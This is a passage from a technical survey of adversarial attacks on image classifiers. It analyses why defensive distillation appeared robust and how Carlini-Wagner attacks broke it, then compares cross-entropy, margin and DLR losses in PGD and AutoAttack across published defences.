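Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with JSMA-F, the version of their saliency-map attack that differentiates softmax probabilities. They attacked 100 test images from each dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong classes for every image, which made 900 attempts per network. An attempt failed if it needed to change more than 112 input values.

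| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The row for $T = 1$ separates the effect of soft labels from that of temperature. The second network still learned from a teacher's probabilities, but training did not push its logits to grow, and the attack worked about as well as on an undefended network.

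Papernot and colleagues also trained a network on artificial soft labels, with 0.9 for the correct class and the same small value for every other class. The attack succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that the defence needs the teacher's information about similar classes. But training on these labels also doesn't push the network to enlarge its logits, so the result is equally consistent with the saturation explanation.

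Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, later left out the teacher and trained a single network at a high temperature. They then set the temperature to 1 and reported the same accuracy and resistance to attack as with the full procedure, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that the temperature provides the protection and the soft labels add little.

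Papernot and colleagues had measured the vanishing gradients. On a CIFAR-10 network distilled at $T = 100$, the average size of the gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 images on the undistilled network. They took this to mean that the distilled network was smoother around each image and therefore harder to fool. However, they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, where numbers lose precision below about $10^{-38}$ and round to zero if they are much smaller.

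A flat output also doesn't mean that the boundary is far away. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the correct class leads by 14 logits and its lead shrinks by 2 per unit of perturbation, so the boundary is 7 units away. If the logits are 100 times larger, the lead is 1,400 and shrinks by 200 per unit. The boundary is still 7 units away, but the slope of the target's probability at the original image drops from about two millionths to zero.

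Their robustness measure has a similar problem. It counts the pixels the attack changes to reach the easiest wrong class, and on MNIST it rose from 1.55% to 14.08% of the image. The limit of 112 pixels is 14.3% of the image, so the higher figure probably comes mostly from failed attempts recorded at the limit. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack later reached the easiest class on a distilled MNIST network by changing an average of 10 pixels, or 1.3% of the image.

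Defensive distillation seemed to work against the fast gradient sign method. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that distillation at $T = 100$ reduced the attack's success rate on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, from 88.03% to below 1.5%. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) found that the gradients had vanished in networks distilled at $T = 50$ on MNIST and on notMNIST, another collection of small character images, and that the attack usually returned the original image unchanged. A distilled MNIST network misclassifies about 1% of unaltered digits, so an attack that changed nothing would have about the same success rate as the one Papernot and McDaniel reported for the distilled network.

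### Why each attack failed

Carlini and Wagner explain that the gradient of a distilled network's softmax output is almost always zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the L-BFGS search makes no progress and stops. DeepFool fails for the same reason. They describe two ways to repair L-BFGS, either replacing cross-entropy with the logit gap or keeping cross-entropy but dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax.

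The second repair divides the logits by $T$, and an L-BFGS attack on the resulting loss no longer fails. That loss is cross-entropy at temperature $T$, which the distilled network was trained to minimise. The failed attacks used cross-entropy at temperature 1, a different function, which makes it harder to say that they failed because they used the training loss.

JSMA-F also fails because of saturation. The derivative of the target's probability contains that probability as a factor, so when the probability rounds to zero, every pixel appears to have no effect.

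JSMA-Z differentiates the logits, so its gradients don't vanish in the softmax, yet it fails on distilled networks too. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to how it weighs the classes. It gives the same weight to raising the smallest logit from −100 to −90, which leaves that class's probability practically zero, as to lowering the largest from 10 to 0, which may change the network's answer. They say distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits larger.

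Larger logits alone can't explain why this flaw makes JSMA-Z fail on distilled networks. JSMA-Z ranks pairs of pixels by $-\alpha\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the pair's effect on the target's logit and $\beta$ is its combined effect on the other logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by 100, which leaves their signs and the ranking of the pairs unchanged, so JSMA-Z would choose the same pixels. Since JSMA-Z works on ordinary networks, distilled networks must differ from them in more than the scale of their logits.

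One possible difference is in the logits of unlikely classes. Soft labels give the network a specific probability to match for every class, while an ordinary label only requires the wrong classes to be improbable. Training on soft labels could therefore change how those logits respond to each pixel, and JSMA-Z depends on the logits of all classes. Carlini and Wagner didn't measure this effect.

Some attacks on logits fail to break defensive distillation, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) also note in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*. They attribute the success of the Carlini-Wagner loss to its comparing only two values, the target's logit and the largest of the others.

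### Dividing the logits by the temperature

The first published break kept the softmax. In July 2016, a month before their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, modified JSMA in three ways. They differentiated the probabilities $\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$, replaced the product $-\alpha\beta$ with the difference $\alpha - \beta$, and searched for one pixel at a time instead of a pair. Their rule selects the pixel $k$ with the largest value of

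$$2\,\frac{\partial \hat p_t}{\partial x_k} - \sum_j \frac{\partial \hat p_j}{\partial x_k}$$

As in JSMA-F, the derivatives of the class probabilities sum to zero, so the attack changes the pixel that raises the target's softened probability fastest. The attack also avoids the weakness of JSMA-Z, because classes with negligible probability contribute almost nothing to the derivative.

The attack reached the chosen class 96.4% of the time against an MNIST network distilled at $T = 100$, changing 36.4 pixels on average. These figures are close to the original JSMA's results on an undefended network, which were 97% and roughly 32 pixels. Carlini and Wagner report that the attack also worked at other temperatures from 1 to 100.

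The modified attack did worse on Carlini and Wagner's own undistilled network, succeeding 86% of the time and changing an average of 45 pixels. They warn that this comparison isn't entirely fair, since they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. It doesn't show that distillation makes a network easier to attack, but it also shows none of the protection that the original tests had reported.

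### The logit-gap attacks

An attacker can use Carlini and Wagner's later attacks without knowing the temperature. The attacks use the difference between two logits directly, and their search over the constant $c$ adjusts to the scale of the logits. If the logits are 100 times larger, the gradient of this difference is also 100 times larger, so a value of $c$ 100 times smaller gives the same balance with the distance term.

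Carlini and Wagner distilled an MNIST and a CIFAR-10 network at $T = 100$ and ran all three attacks on them. Every attack succeeded on every image. The table compares the mean distances on the distilled and ordinary networks for randomly chosen targets.

| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
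| CIFAR-10, L0 | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "has added almost no value". This fairly describes the MNIST results, where the distances rose by 13% to 25%. On CIFAR-10, however, the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about 80%. The perturbations were still very small, since an L∞ distance of 0.023 is about six brightness levels out of 255. But the increase is too large to dismiss, and without several networks of each kind, we can't tell whether distillation caused it or the two networks happened to differ.

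The paper's mean L∞ distance of 0.002 for the easiest targets on the distilled CIFAR-10 network must be wrong. The smallest change an image file can store is 0.0039, so even if a fifth of the images needed no change, the mean could not fall below 0.003.

Carlini and Wagner also retrained the MNIST network at temperatures from 1 to 100. As in the original study, JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose. But the mean distance found by the L2 attack was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). If higher temperatures had moved the decision boundary away from the images, that distance should have grown. Carlini and Wagner report this test only for MNIST, so it doesn't explain the longer distances on CIFAR-10.

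Minimising the perturbation isn't essential to the break. Liu and colleagues used the same logit gap with a fixed limit $\varepsilon$ on the change to each pixel and no distance term. They kept the image within the limit by adapting Carlini and Wagner's change of variables:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{2}\tanh(w_i) + \frac{b_i + a_i}{2}$$

where $a_i = \max(x_i - \varepsilon, 0)$ and $b_i = \min(x_i + \varepsilon, 1)$ are the pixel's lower and upper limits. Liu and colleagues report 100% success on distilled networks. The logit gap therefore works there with either way of controlling size.

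### Examples made on another network

An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and trying them on the distilled one. The confidence parameter $\kappa$ helps by making the ordinary network misclassify the image by a wide margin, so the distilled network is more likely to misclassify it too, despite the differences between the two networks.

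Carlini and Wagner first tested this on two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. The share of examples that fooled the second network rose steadily as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When they replaced the second network with one distilled at $T = 100$, the share reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$.

The higher value could mean that the distilled network's boundaries are slightly farther away, or only that they differ more from those of the first network. A larger $\kappa$ also requires a larger perturbation, so the test shows that adversarial examples exist but not how close the nearest one is. The test's advantage is that saturation in the defended network cannot affect it.

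An attacker doesn't always need high-confidence examples. Ross and Doshi-Velez made examples on other networks with the one-step fast gradient sign method, which has no confidence parameter. Distilled networks generally did no better on them than undefended networks, and often did worse. Liu and colleagues also transferred examples, for the case where the attacker can see only output probabilities. They attacked a version of the network distilled at a low temperature and used the resulting examples against the high-temperature one.

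The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that distillation can be seen as an example of gradient masking, a defence that hides the gradients an attacker would follow but does not remove the adversarial examples. According to the survey, Papernot and his co-author extended distillation in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) to deal with its numerical instabilities.

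### Was it the targeting?

Katzir and Elovici reject the usual account of why the defence failed, which credits the sophistication of Carlini and Wagner's attack. They argue that much simpler attacks also defeat distillation if they are targeted. Their main example is the targeted version of the fast gradient sign method.

Ross and Doshi-Velez had already observed this. When they targeted the digit one higher than the correct digit, the gradients of their distilled networks no longer vanished, and the networks proved as vulnerable as undefended ones.

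To study the difference, Katzir and Elovici reduced MNIST to two randomly chosen digits and distilled a network at $T = 30$, which made its logits about 15 times larger. The untargeted gradient sign method, its iterative version and JSMA all failed. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded, as did the targeted versions of both gradient sign methods. Katzir and Elovici were surprised that the targeted and untargeted gradient sign methods gave different results, because with only two classes, moving away from one means moving towards the other.

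They explain the result with the cross-entropy algebra described earlier. When the network is confident, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit approaches zero in an untargeted attack, while the derivative with respect to the target's logit approaches −1 in a targeted one.

The same algebra limits their conclusion, because with two classes both attacks would take the same signed step in exact arithmetic. The difference in their experiment must therefore come from rounding. An untargeted attack can also work on such a network, because its logit margin is the same function as the targeted logit gap, which Carlini and Wagner's attack used successfully.

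Katzir and Elovici's proof that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks therefore applies only to attacks on cross-entropy at temperature 1. Targeting isn't sufficient either, as the results on distilled networks show. All but the first of these attacks are targeted:

| Attack | What it differentiates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (Papernot and McDaniel) | Cross-entropy of the correct class | Under 1.5% success |
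| Targeted gradient sign (Ross and Doshi-Velez; Katzir and Elovici) | Cross-entropy of the target | Succeeds |
| L-BFGS (Carlini and Wagner) | Cross-entropy of the target | Fails |
| JSMA-F (Papernot and colleagues) | Softmax probabilities | 0.45% success |
| JSMA-Z (Carlini and Wagner) | All logits, with equal weight | Fails |
| Modified JSMA (Carlini and Wagner) | Softmax of the logits divided by $T$ | 96.4% success |
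| L0, L2 and L∞ attacks (Carlini and Wagner) | The target's logit and its strongest rival's | 100% success |

Katzir and Elovici treat JSMA as an exception. They say it needs one pixel to raise the target's probability and another to lower the correct class's, and that distillation removes the gradient for the second. But the gradient for the target also vanishes, because JSMA-F differentiates the probability rather than its logarithm. Taking the logarithm would cancel the tiny factor that makes the gradient vanish.

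The logarithm is also the most likely explanation for the conflict between L-BFGS and the targeted gradient sign method, which use the same loss. Code that computes the softmax before taking the logarithm can lose the gradient. Carlini and Wagner's description of softmax outputs rounding to zero suggests that their L-BFGS attack computed the loss this way.

Katzir and Elovici also argue, more broadly, that blocking targeted attacks would require a network to lose its ability to learn, because these attacks use the same kind of gradient as training, only with a different label. This doesn't follow, because a defence can leave the gradient in place and ensure that following it within the allowed perturbation budget doesn't lead to an error. Training on adversarial examples is meant to do this, and networks trained this way still learn.

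### The result that nobody explained

One result doesn't fit any of these explanations. Carlini and Wagner report that the fast gradient sign method initially fails on distilled networks because its gradients are zero, but that it still fails after they divide the logits by $T$, and they are "unable to explain this phenomenon". They cite Papernot and McDaniel's report at this point, but it describes only ordinary attacks on a network running at temperature 1.

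Carlini and Wagner's result seems to contradict those of Ross and Doshi-Velez and of Katzir and Elovici, perhaps partly because each group counts success differently. Carlini and Wagner define the method in its targeted form, so an attack succeeds only if the network outputs the chosen class. Even on their ordinary MNIST network, one signed step reached a random target only 42% of the time. Ross and Doshi-Velez measure accuracy, so any wrong digit counts as a success. Katzir and Elovici's problem has only two classes, so any error gives the target class.

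The way of counting can't explain why dividing by $T$ didn't help. If a distilled network were an ordinary network with its logits multiplied by $T$, the division would restore the ordinary gradient at every image, and the attack would succeed as often as it does on an ordinary network. Distilled networks must therefore differ in more than scale. The failure of JSMA-Z also shows this, and the longer distances on CIFAR-10 may be another sign.

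Curvature may partly explain that difference. The fast gradient sign method takes one large step and relies on the logits changing almost linearly along it. An iterative attack recalculates the gradient at each step, which may be why dividing by $T$ was enough for L-BFGS. Running the iterative gradient sign method on the same distilled networks, with the logits divided by $T$, would test this, but Carlini and Wagner don't report that experiment.

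## Changing only the loss: AutoAttack's comparison of cross-entropy, margin and ratio losses

The attacks that broke defensive distillation differed from the failed ones in several ways, so their success doesn't show how much the loss alone contributes. PGD allows a cleaner test because an attacker can change only the loss and keep the norm, budget, step rule and number of steps the same.

Mądry and colleagues used PGD to maximise cross-entropy, but the algorithm works with any loss that has a gradient. To use Carlini and Wagner's loss in PGD, the attacker drops the distance term and the search over $c$, because the budget $\varepsilon$ already limits the perturbation. The clipping at $-\kappa$ is also unnecessary, because every image within the budget counts equally and the attack can safely continue after it has caused an error. For an untargeted attack, the remaining loss is the logit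 margin.

### One network at four scales

In the earlier example of saturation, Croce and Hein made PGD on cross-entropy much stronger by dividing a network's logits by a constant. The network, a ResNet-18 that Atzmon and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, classifies 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Croce and Hein attacked 1,000 images with an L∞ budget of 0.031 and divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. The network has the same adversarial examples at all four scales, so a reliable attack should give the same robust accuracy at each.

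Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, plotted the gap between the two largest logits on this network, which reaches about 25,000. In 32-bit arithmetic the cross-entropy gradient is zero when the gap exceeds about 103, so an image with a gap of 20,000 gives no gradient until the attacker divides its logits by almost 200.

Croce and Hein also attacked the whole test set without rescaling, using seven versions of PGD with five random starts each. With cross-entropy, all seven left a robust accuracy of exactly 78.94%. This suggests that the steps had almost no effect and that the few errors came mostly from the random starts. With the margin loss, the seven versions left a robust accuracy between 40.0% and 42.3%.

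The margin also depends on the scale of the logits, although only an extreme rescaling could hide its gradient. Croce and Hein wanted a loss that changes only when the decision could change. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the decision nor the margin, but multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes the margin without changing the decision.

### Dividing one logit gap by another

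Croce and Hein remove the scale by dividing the margin by another difference between logits. The lead of the first class over the second would not work as the divisor, because the loss would then be −1 for every correctly classified image. They use the lead of the first class over the third. With $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3$ standing for the classes in descending order of their logits, the difference of logits ratio is

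$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

For a correctly classified image, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0. It becomes positive when the network makes an error.

The targeted form replaces the numerator with $z_t - z_y$. If it kept the same denominator, the numbers above and below the line would differ only in sign in an attack on the third-ranked class, and the loss would stay at −1 with no gradient. Croce and Hein therefore average the third and fourth logits in the denominator:

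$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

Suppose a four-class network gives an image the logits (10, 6, 4, 2), and class 1 is correct. The table shows each loss before and after multiplying the logits by 100.

| Loss | Logits (10, 6, 4, 2) | Logits (1000, 600, 400, 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.021 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Margin | −4 | −400 |
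| DLR | −4/6 = −0.67 | −400/600 = −0.67 |
| Targeted DLR, class 2 | −4/7 = −0.57 | −400/700 = −0.57 |
| Targeted DLR, class 3 | −6/7 = −0.86 | −600/700 = −0.86 |

The denominator removes the scale, and according to Croce and Hein it also favours images on which the second class is close to the first and well above the third, which biases the attack towards changing the decision. But it can also steer the attack away from an error. If a step changes the logits from (10, 6, 4, 2) to (12, 7, 4, 2), the correct class leads by 5 instead of 4, so the image is further from an error, but the DLR loss still rises from −0.67 to −0.63 because the denominator grows from 6 to 8.

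The gradient shows how this happens. For a correctly classified image it is

$$\nabla \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{(z_{\pi_2}-z_{\pi_3})\,\nabla(z_{\pi_2}-z_{\pi_1}) + (z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_2})\,\nabla(z_{\pi_2}-z_{\pi_3})}{(z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3})^2}$$

The term $\nabla(z_{\pi_2}-z_{\pi_1})$ is the margin's gradient. The term $\nabla(z_{\pi_2}-z_{\pi_3})$ only separates the second class from the third, which doesn't help cause an error. At the original logits, the margin's gradient has a weight of 2 and the other term has a weight of 4. The margin's gradient has the larger weight only once the correct class's lead over the second class is smaller than the gap between the second and third classes.

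### Three losses and 43 networks

Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks from published defences against L∞ attacks. They ran ordinary PGD and PGD with momentum, each with three step sizes, and APGD, their version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Every attack used 100 steps and five random starts.

APGD begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$, large enough to take a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. At fixed checkpoints, the first after 22 of the 100 steps, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the last checkpoint left it unchanged and the highest loss found hasn't improved since then. After each reduction, it resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. These rules depend only on whether the loss goes up, so they apply equally to all three losses.

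The table shows the mean robust accuracy for APGD and for the version of PGD that most often did best.

| Optimiser | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step size ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Only the loss changes within each row. On these averages, the loss matters more than the step rule. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowers the mean by about 4.5 points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowers it by at most 1 to 2 points.

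But on almost none of the networks was the difference between the losses close to the average. With APGD, accuracy was 85 points lower with the margin loss than with cross-entropy on one network by Pang and colleagues, 39 points lower on Atzmon and colleagues' network, and 24 points lower on an MNIST network by Taghanaki and colleagues. These three networks account for about three-quarters of the total difference. On the other 40, the margin loss was stronger by an average of about 1.2 points. Cross-entropy was stronger on at least 14 of the 43 networks.

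DLR's advantage over the margin is even more concentrated, coming from five CIFAR-10 networks on which DLR left accuracy 3 to 27 points lower. On the other 38 networks, the margin was stronger by 0.6 points on average. On all five networks that favoured DLR, plain PGD with the very large step size of $2\varepsilon$ beat APGD for each of the three losses. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss so that its gradient is a poor guide, and that PGD with huge steps works as an informed random search. DLR's lower average therefore comes from networks on which following the gradient works badly. Croce and Hein prefer DLR because its failures are less severe. When the best results for each loss are compared, the margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR on some network and never more than 5 points better.

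Later comparisons agree that the margin loss is usually stronger on ordinary networks. Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on 30 networks, using the same momentum and step sizes, and the margin loss left lower accuracy than untargeted DLR on all 30. Some of the differences were only 0.01 or 0.02 points, and they used a single random seed, but 30 differences in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance.

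Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between the three losses under the L2 norm. The results differed by at most 0.8 points on each of five CIFAR-10 networks and one ImageNet network, and cross-entropy was strongest on four of the six. The differences are probably small because none of these networks saturates. They don't show that an L2 budget protects an attack from saturation, since a gradient of zero has no direction under either norm.

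### Separating the loss from targeting and restarts

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Two of its four attacks are versions of APGD. The first runs once on cross-entropy, and the second runs nine times on targeted DLR, aiming at a different wrong class each time. The other two are FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

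AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of the 49 networks tested that had no random components, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. APGD on cross-entropy was as much as 89 points behind the best of AutoAttack's four attacks on a given network, while APGD on targeted DLR was never more than 12 points behind.

The 89 points come from Pang and colleagues' network, which had an accuracy of 89.48% under cross-entropy and 0.00% under targeted DLR. The two attacks differ in more than the loss, since the DLR attack makes nine targeted runs and the cross-entropy attack makes one untargeted run. But the loss explains nearly all of the difference in accuracy, because with five untargeted runs for each loss, accuracy is still 85.58% under cross-entropy, compared with about 0.1% under the margin loss and 0.49% under DLR.

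The answer is less simple for a network by Zhang and Xu, whose paper reported a robust accuracy of 68.7%.

| Attack | Runs per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 1 | 71.40% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 5 | 69.36% |
| APGD on the margin | 5 | 64.4% |
| APGD on untargeted DLR | 5 | 49.40% |
| APGD on targeted DLR | 9, one per wrong class | 37.54% |
| AutoAttack | all four attacks | 36.45% |

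The extra starts lower the accuracy by 2 points, and replacing cross-entropy with untargeted DLR lowers it by another 20. Targeting each class in turn lowers it by a further 12, although some of that may come from making nine runs instead of five. Only about 20 points of the 34-point drop from 71.40% to 37.54% therefore come from a test that changes only the loss. The step rule also matters, since PGD on cross-entropy with steps of $2\varepsilon$ left 62.52%, which is lower than APGD's result with the margin.

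Targeted DLR also left networks with lower accuracy than untargeted DLR in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, usually by 1 to 4 points. On MNIST, the untargeted form was usually stronger. Croce and Hein didn't try cross-entropy against each class in turn, so their results don't show whether targeting would have helped cross-entropy as much.

### Networks with random components

Some defences add a random component, so the network can give different answers to the same image. Croce and Hein attacked these networks by averaging 20 gradients at each step, and measured mean accuracy over five runs. Cross-entropy reduced accuracy more than untargeted DLR in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points. The largest gap was on the JEM-0 network, where accuracy was 7.19% under the cross-entropy attack and 12.63% under the DLR attack.

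Croce and Hein point out that maximising cross-entropy minimises the network's confidence in the correct class. This is useful against a randomised network, which might classify an image only just across the boundary correctly on the next run. DLR can stop too early against such a network. If the correct class has fallen to third place, DLR's numerator and denominator are the same size, so the loss is exactly 1 and its gradient is zero. The attack then has no direction in which to push the image further, which is harmless if a single error is enough but a problem if the error has to persist despite the randomness.

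This can't be the whole explanation, though. Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 as if it were an ordinary network, without averaging gradients, because its random component has little influence. They then reused its adversarial images on two related networks, so six of the nine comparisons rest on two sets of attacks. They also left the margin and targeted DLR losses out of these tests. The results are a good reason to keep cross-entropy in AutoAttack, but they don't show that it generally beats logit losses on randomised networks.

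### When the logits are too close together

Cross-entropy fails when very large logits saturate it. Small differences between logits can also weaken it, because its gradient then spreads over many wrong classes. This seems to happen with models trained by geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), which trains on adversarial examples but gives more weight to images that PGD can misclassify in a few steps.

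In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied a GAIRAT network's logits by 10, then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy. They did the same to a network trained with standard adversarial training and to one trained with friendly adversarial training, which uses the mildest adversarial examples that still cause an error.

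| Training method | Robust accuracy reported for ordinary PGD | Robust accuracy with logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

GAIRAT looks 7 points more robust than standard adversarial training under ordinary PGD, but almost 3 points less robust by the lower figure for each network. The ordinary PGD figures come from the methods' own papers, and Hitaj and colleagues retrained the GAIRAT network themselves, so the first and second columns may describe different networks. They also tried logit scales from 0.01 to 100 on their own copies of the networks. The attack on GAIRAT was strongest at a scale of 10, while the attacks on the other two were strongest with the logits unchanged.

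Hitaj and colleagues explain that the larger scale restores a vanished gradient, and they cite Croce and Hein's experiment as support. But Croce and Hein divided the logits by their constant, while Hitaj and colleagues multiplied the logits by theirs. Multiplication makes the softmax more extreme, so it can't undo saturation.

A better explanation is that the multiplication makes cross-entropy behave more like the margin. Suppose the two strongest wrong classes are only 0.2 logits apart. Between them, cross-entropy splits the weight 55% to 45%. Multiplying the logits by 10 puts them 2 logits apart and changes the split to 88% and 12%, so the attack concentrates on the stronger class. On networks whose correct class already leads by several logits, the multiplication also pushes the softmax towards saturation, which would explain why the attack got weaker on the other two networks. If this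 is right, PGD on the margin should do about as well against GAIRAT as the rescaled attack did, but Hitaj and colleagues didn't report that test.

There is clearer evidence for a defence called hypersphere embedding, which replaces the logits with cosines. A network's last layer computes each logit from a vector of features $h$ and a vector of weights $W_k$:

$$z_k = W_k \cdot h + b_k = \|W_k\|\,\|h\| \cos\theta_k + b_k$$

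Hypersphere embedding discards the lengths of the two vectors and uses only the cosine of the angle between them, which lies between −1 and 1. Yu and Xu's plot for a network trained this way shows leads of less than one logit.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, measured how adding hypersphere embedding to TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, affected the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy rose from 55.23% to 61.45% under PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It fell from 52.67% to 52.08% under PGD on the margin loss, and from 50.06% to 49.86% under AutoAttack. Testing only with cross-entropy would therefore have shown a 6-point improvement from a defence that had made the network no more robust.

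Xu and colleagues' scale-invariant PGD leaves the network unchanged but computes the attack's cross-entropy from the cosines, multiplied by 15. Rescaling the logits doesn't change any angle, so it doesn't change the attack. The cosines differ by at most 2, so the softmax's inputs differ by at most 30, far too little for its terms to underflow. The drawback is that the class with the largest cosine isn't always the class with the largest logit, since the weight vectors can differ in length and each class has its own constant $b_k$.

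The scale-invariant attack paper compared four losses using 20-step PGD on seven CIFAR-10 networks. Mean robust accuracy was 60.2% with cross-entropy, 59.7% with DLR, 57.8% with the margin loss and 57.3% with the paper's own cosine-based loss. The cosine-based loss gave the lowest accuracy on every network, but its mean was only 0.5 points below that of the margin loss, which was already 2.4 points below cross-entropy. The paper's printed formulas for the margin and DLR losses use softmax probabilities where the original losses use logits. If its code does too, the scale-invariant attack was compared with weaker versions of those losses.

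### How much rounding explains

Most networks don't saturate, yet PGD on cross-entropy still overestimates their robustness. On the TRADES network that Yu and Xu examined, the correct class's logit exceeds the next largest by at most 10, far below the gap of 103 at which the gradient vanishes. They still attribute the overestimate to floating-point arithmetic, because a gradient can contain rounding errors long before it vanishes.

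To test this, Yu and Xu rescaled the logits at every step of PGD so that the largest logit always exceeded the second largest by the same amount, $T$. The attack was strongest with $T$ near 1 and weaker at smaller and larger values. The calculated rounding error in the gradient was also smallest near 1. They conclude that rounding is a critical cause of overestimated robustness.

Yu and Xu also repeated the attack in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and the results make this hard to accept. Going from 32 to 64 bits makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller, so if those errors were weakening the attack, it should have become noticeably stronger. But the accuracy under ordinary PGD hardly changed, and the curves for different values of $T$ had similar shapes at all three precisions. Precision changed only the value of $T$ at which the attack failed completely, because 16-bit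 arithmetic underflows at a lead of about 17 and 64-bit arithmetic at about 744. Yu and Xu take this as a reason not to rely on higher precision. It is also evidence that something other than rounding determines how well the attack works below those limits.

Rounding does matter in 16-bit arithmetic, where ordinary networks can reach the limit. TensorFlow and PyTorch make this worse by default because they average the loss over all the images in a batch, which divides each image's gradient by the number of images. With 128 images, this lowers the 16-bit limit from a lead of about 17 to about 12. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compares averaged and summed losses at 16-bit and 32-bit precision to test whether vanishing gradients weaken attacks in large batches.

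The way the loss weights the wrong classes is a more likely reason for the best value of $T$. Yu and Xu's rescaled cross-entropy fixes $T$ at 1. With logits (10, 2, 0), it gives the third class 44% of the wrong-class weight. If the attack brings the logits to (5, 4, 2), the lead is 1 and the third class gets 12%. At (4.1, 4, 2), the lead is 0.1, so the loss multiplies the logits by 10 and the third class gets practically nothing. The attack therefore targets several wrong classes at first and concentrates on the nearest one as it approaches the boundary, and it would do so even in exact arithmetic.

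The 2025 comparison by Yu and colleagues suggests that rescaled cross-entropy has an advantage over the margin. Atzmon and colleagues' network kept 79.12% accuracy under attacks using ordinary cross-entropy, 40.07% with the margin and 40.15% with rescaled cross-entropy. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks tested under L∞, accuracy was on average 1.1 points lower with the margin than with ordinary cross-entropy, and 2.2 points lower with rescaled cross-entropy. An attacker can therefore do better with the training loss than with the margin, as long as the scale of the logits is controlled.

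They also tested their newer loss, which recalculates $T$ at every step to minimise the bound on the rounding error. It never changed the result by more than 0.2 points on these 15 networks. If rounding were the main problem, handling it more carefully should have made a bigger difference.

Another explanation, from Yu and Xu, is that the margin loss is weaker because it ignores most of the logits. They tested this by scaling the logits so that all but a chosen number of classes underflowed and dropped out of the cross-entropy gradient. The attack got stronger as more classes took part. However, each number of classes required a different scale, so the experiment changed the weights of the remaining classes as well as their number.

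None of these losses fully replaces a targeted search. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with the method from *MMA Training*, the newer loss of Yu and colleagues reduced accuracy to 47.05%, the lowest of the six attacks they compared, but AutoAttack reduced it to 39.76%. Croce and Hein had attacked a smaller network trained the same way. Their untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to between 49% and 51%, and the choice among the three losses changed the result by less than one point. Targeting each wrong class in turn with DLR reduced accuracy to 41.74%, about 8 points lower.

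## Defences against which the logit margin also fails

An attack on the logit margin avoids the softmax, but it still relies on the gradients of the network's logits. The margin can have many local maxima, or its gradient can point away from the nearest misclassified input. A defence that causes either problem can resist PGD on both the training loss and the margin, even though the network still has many adversarial examples.

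### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

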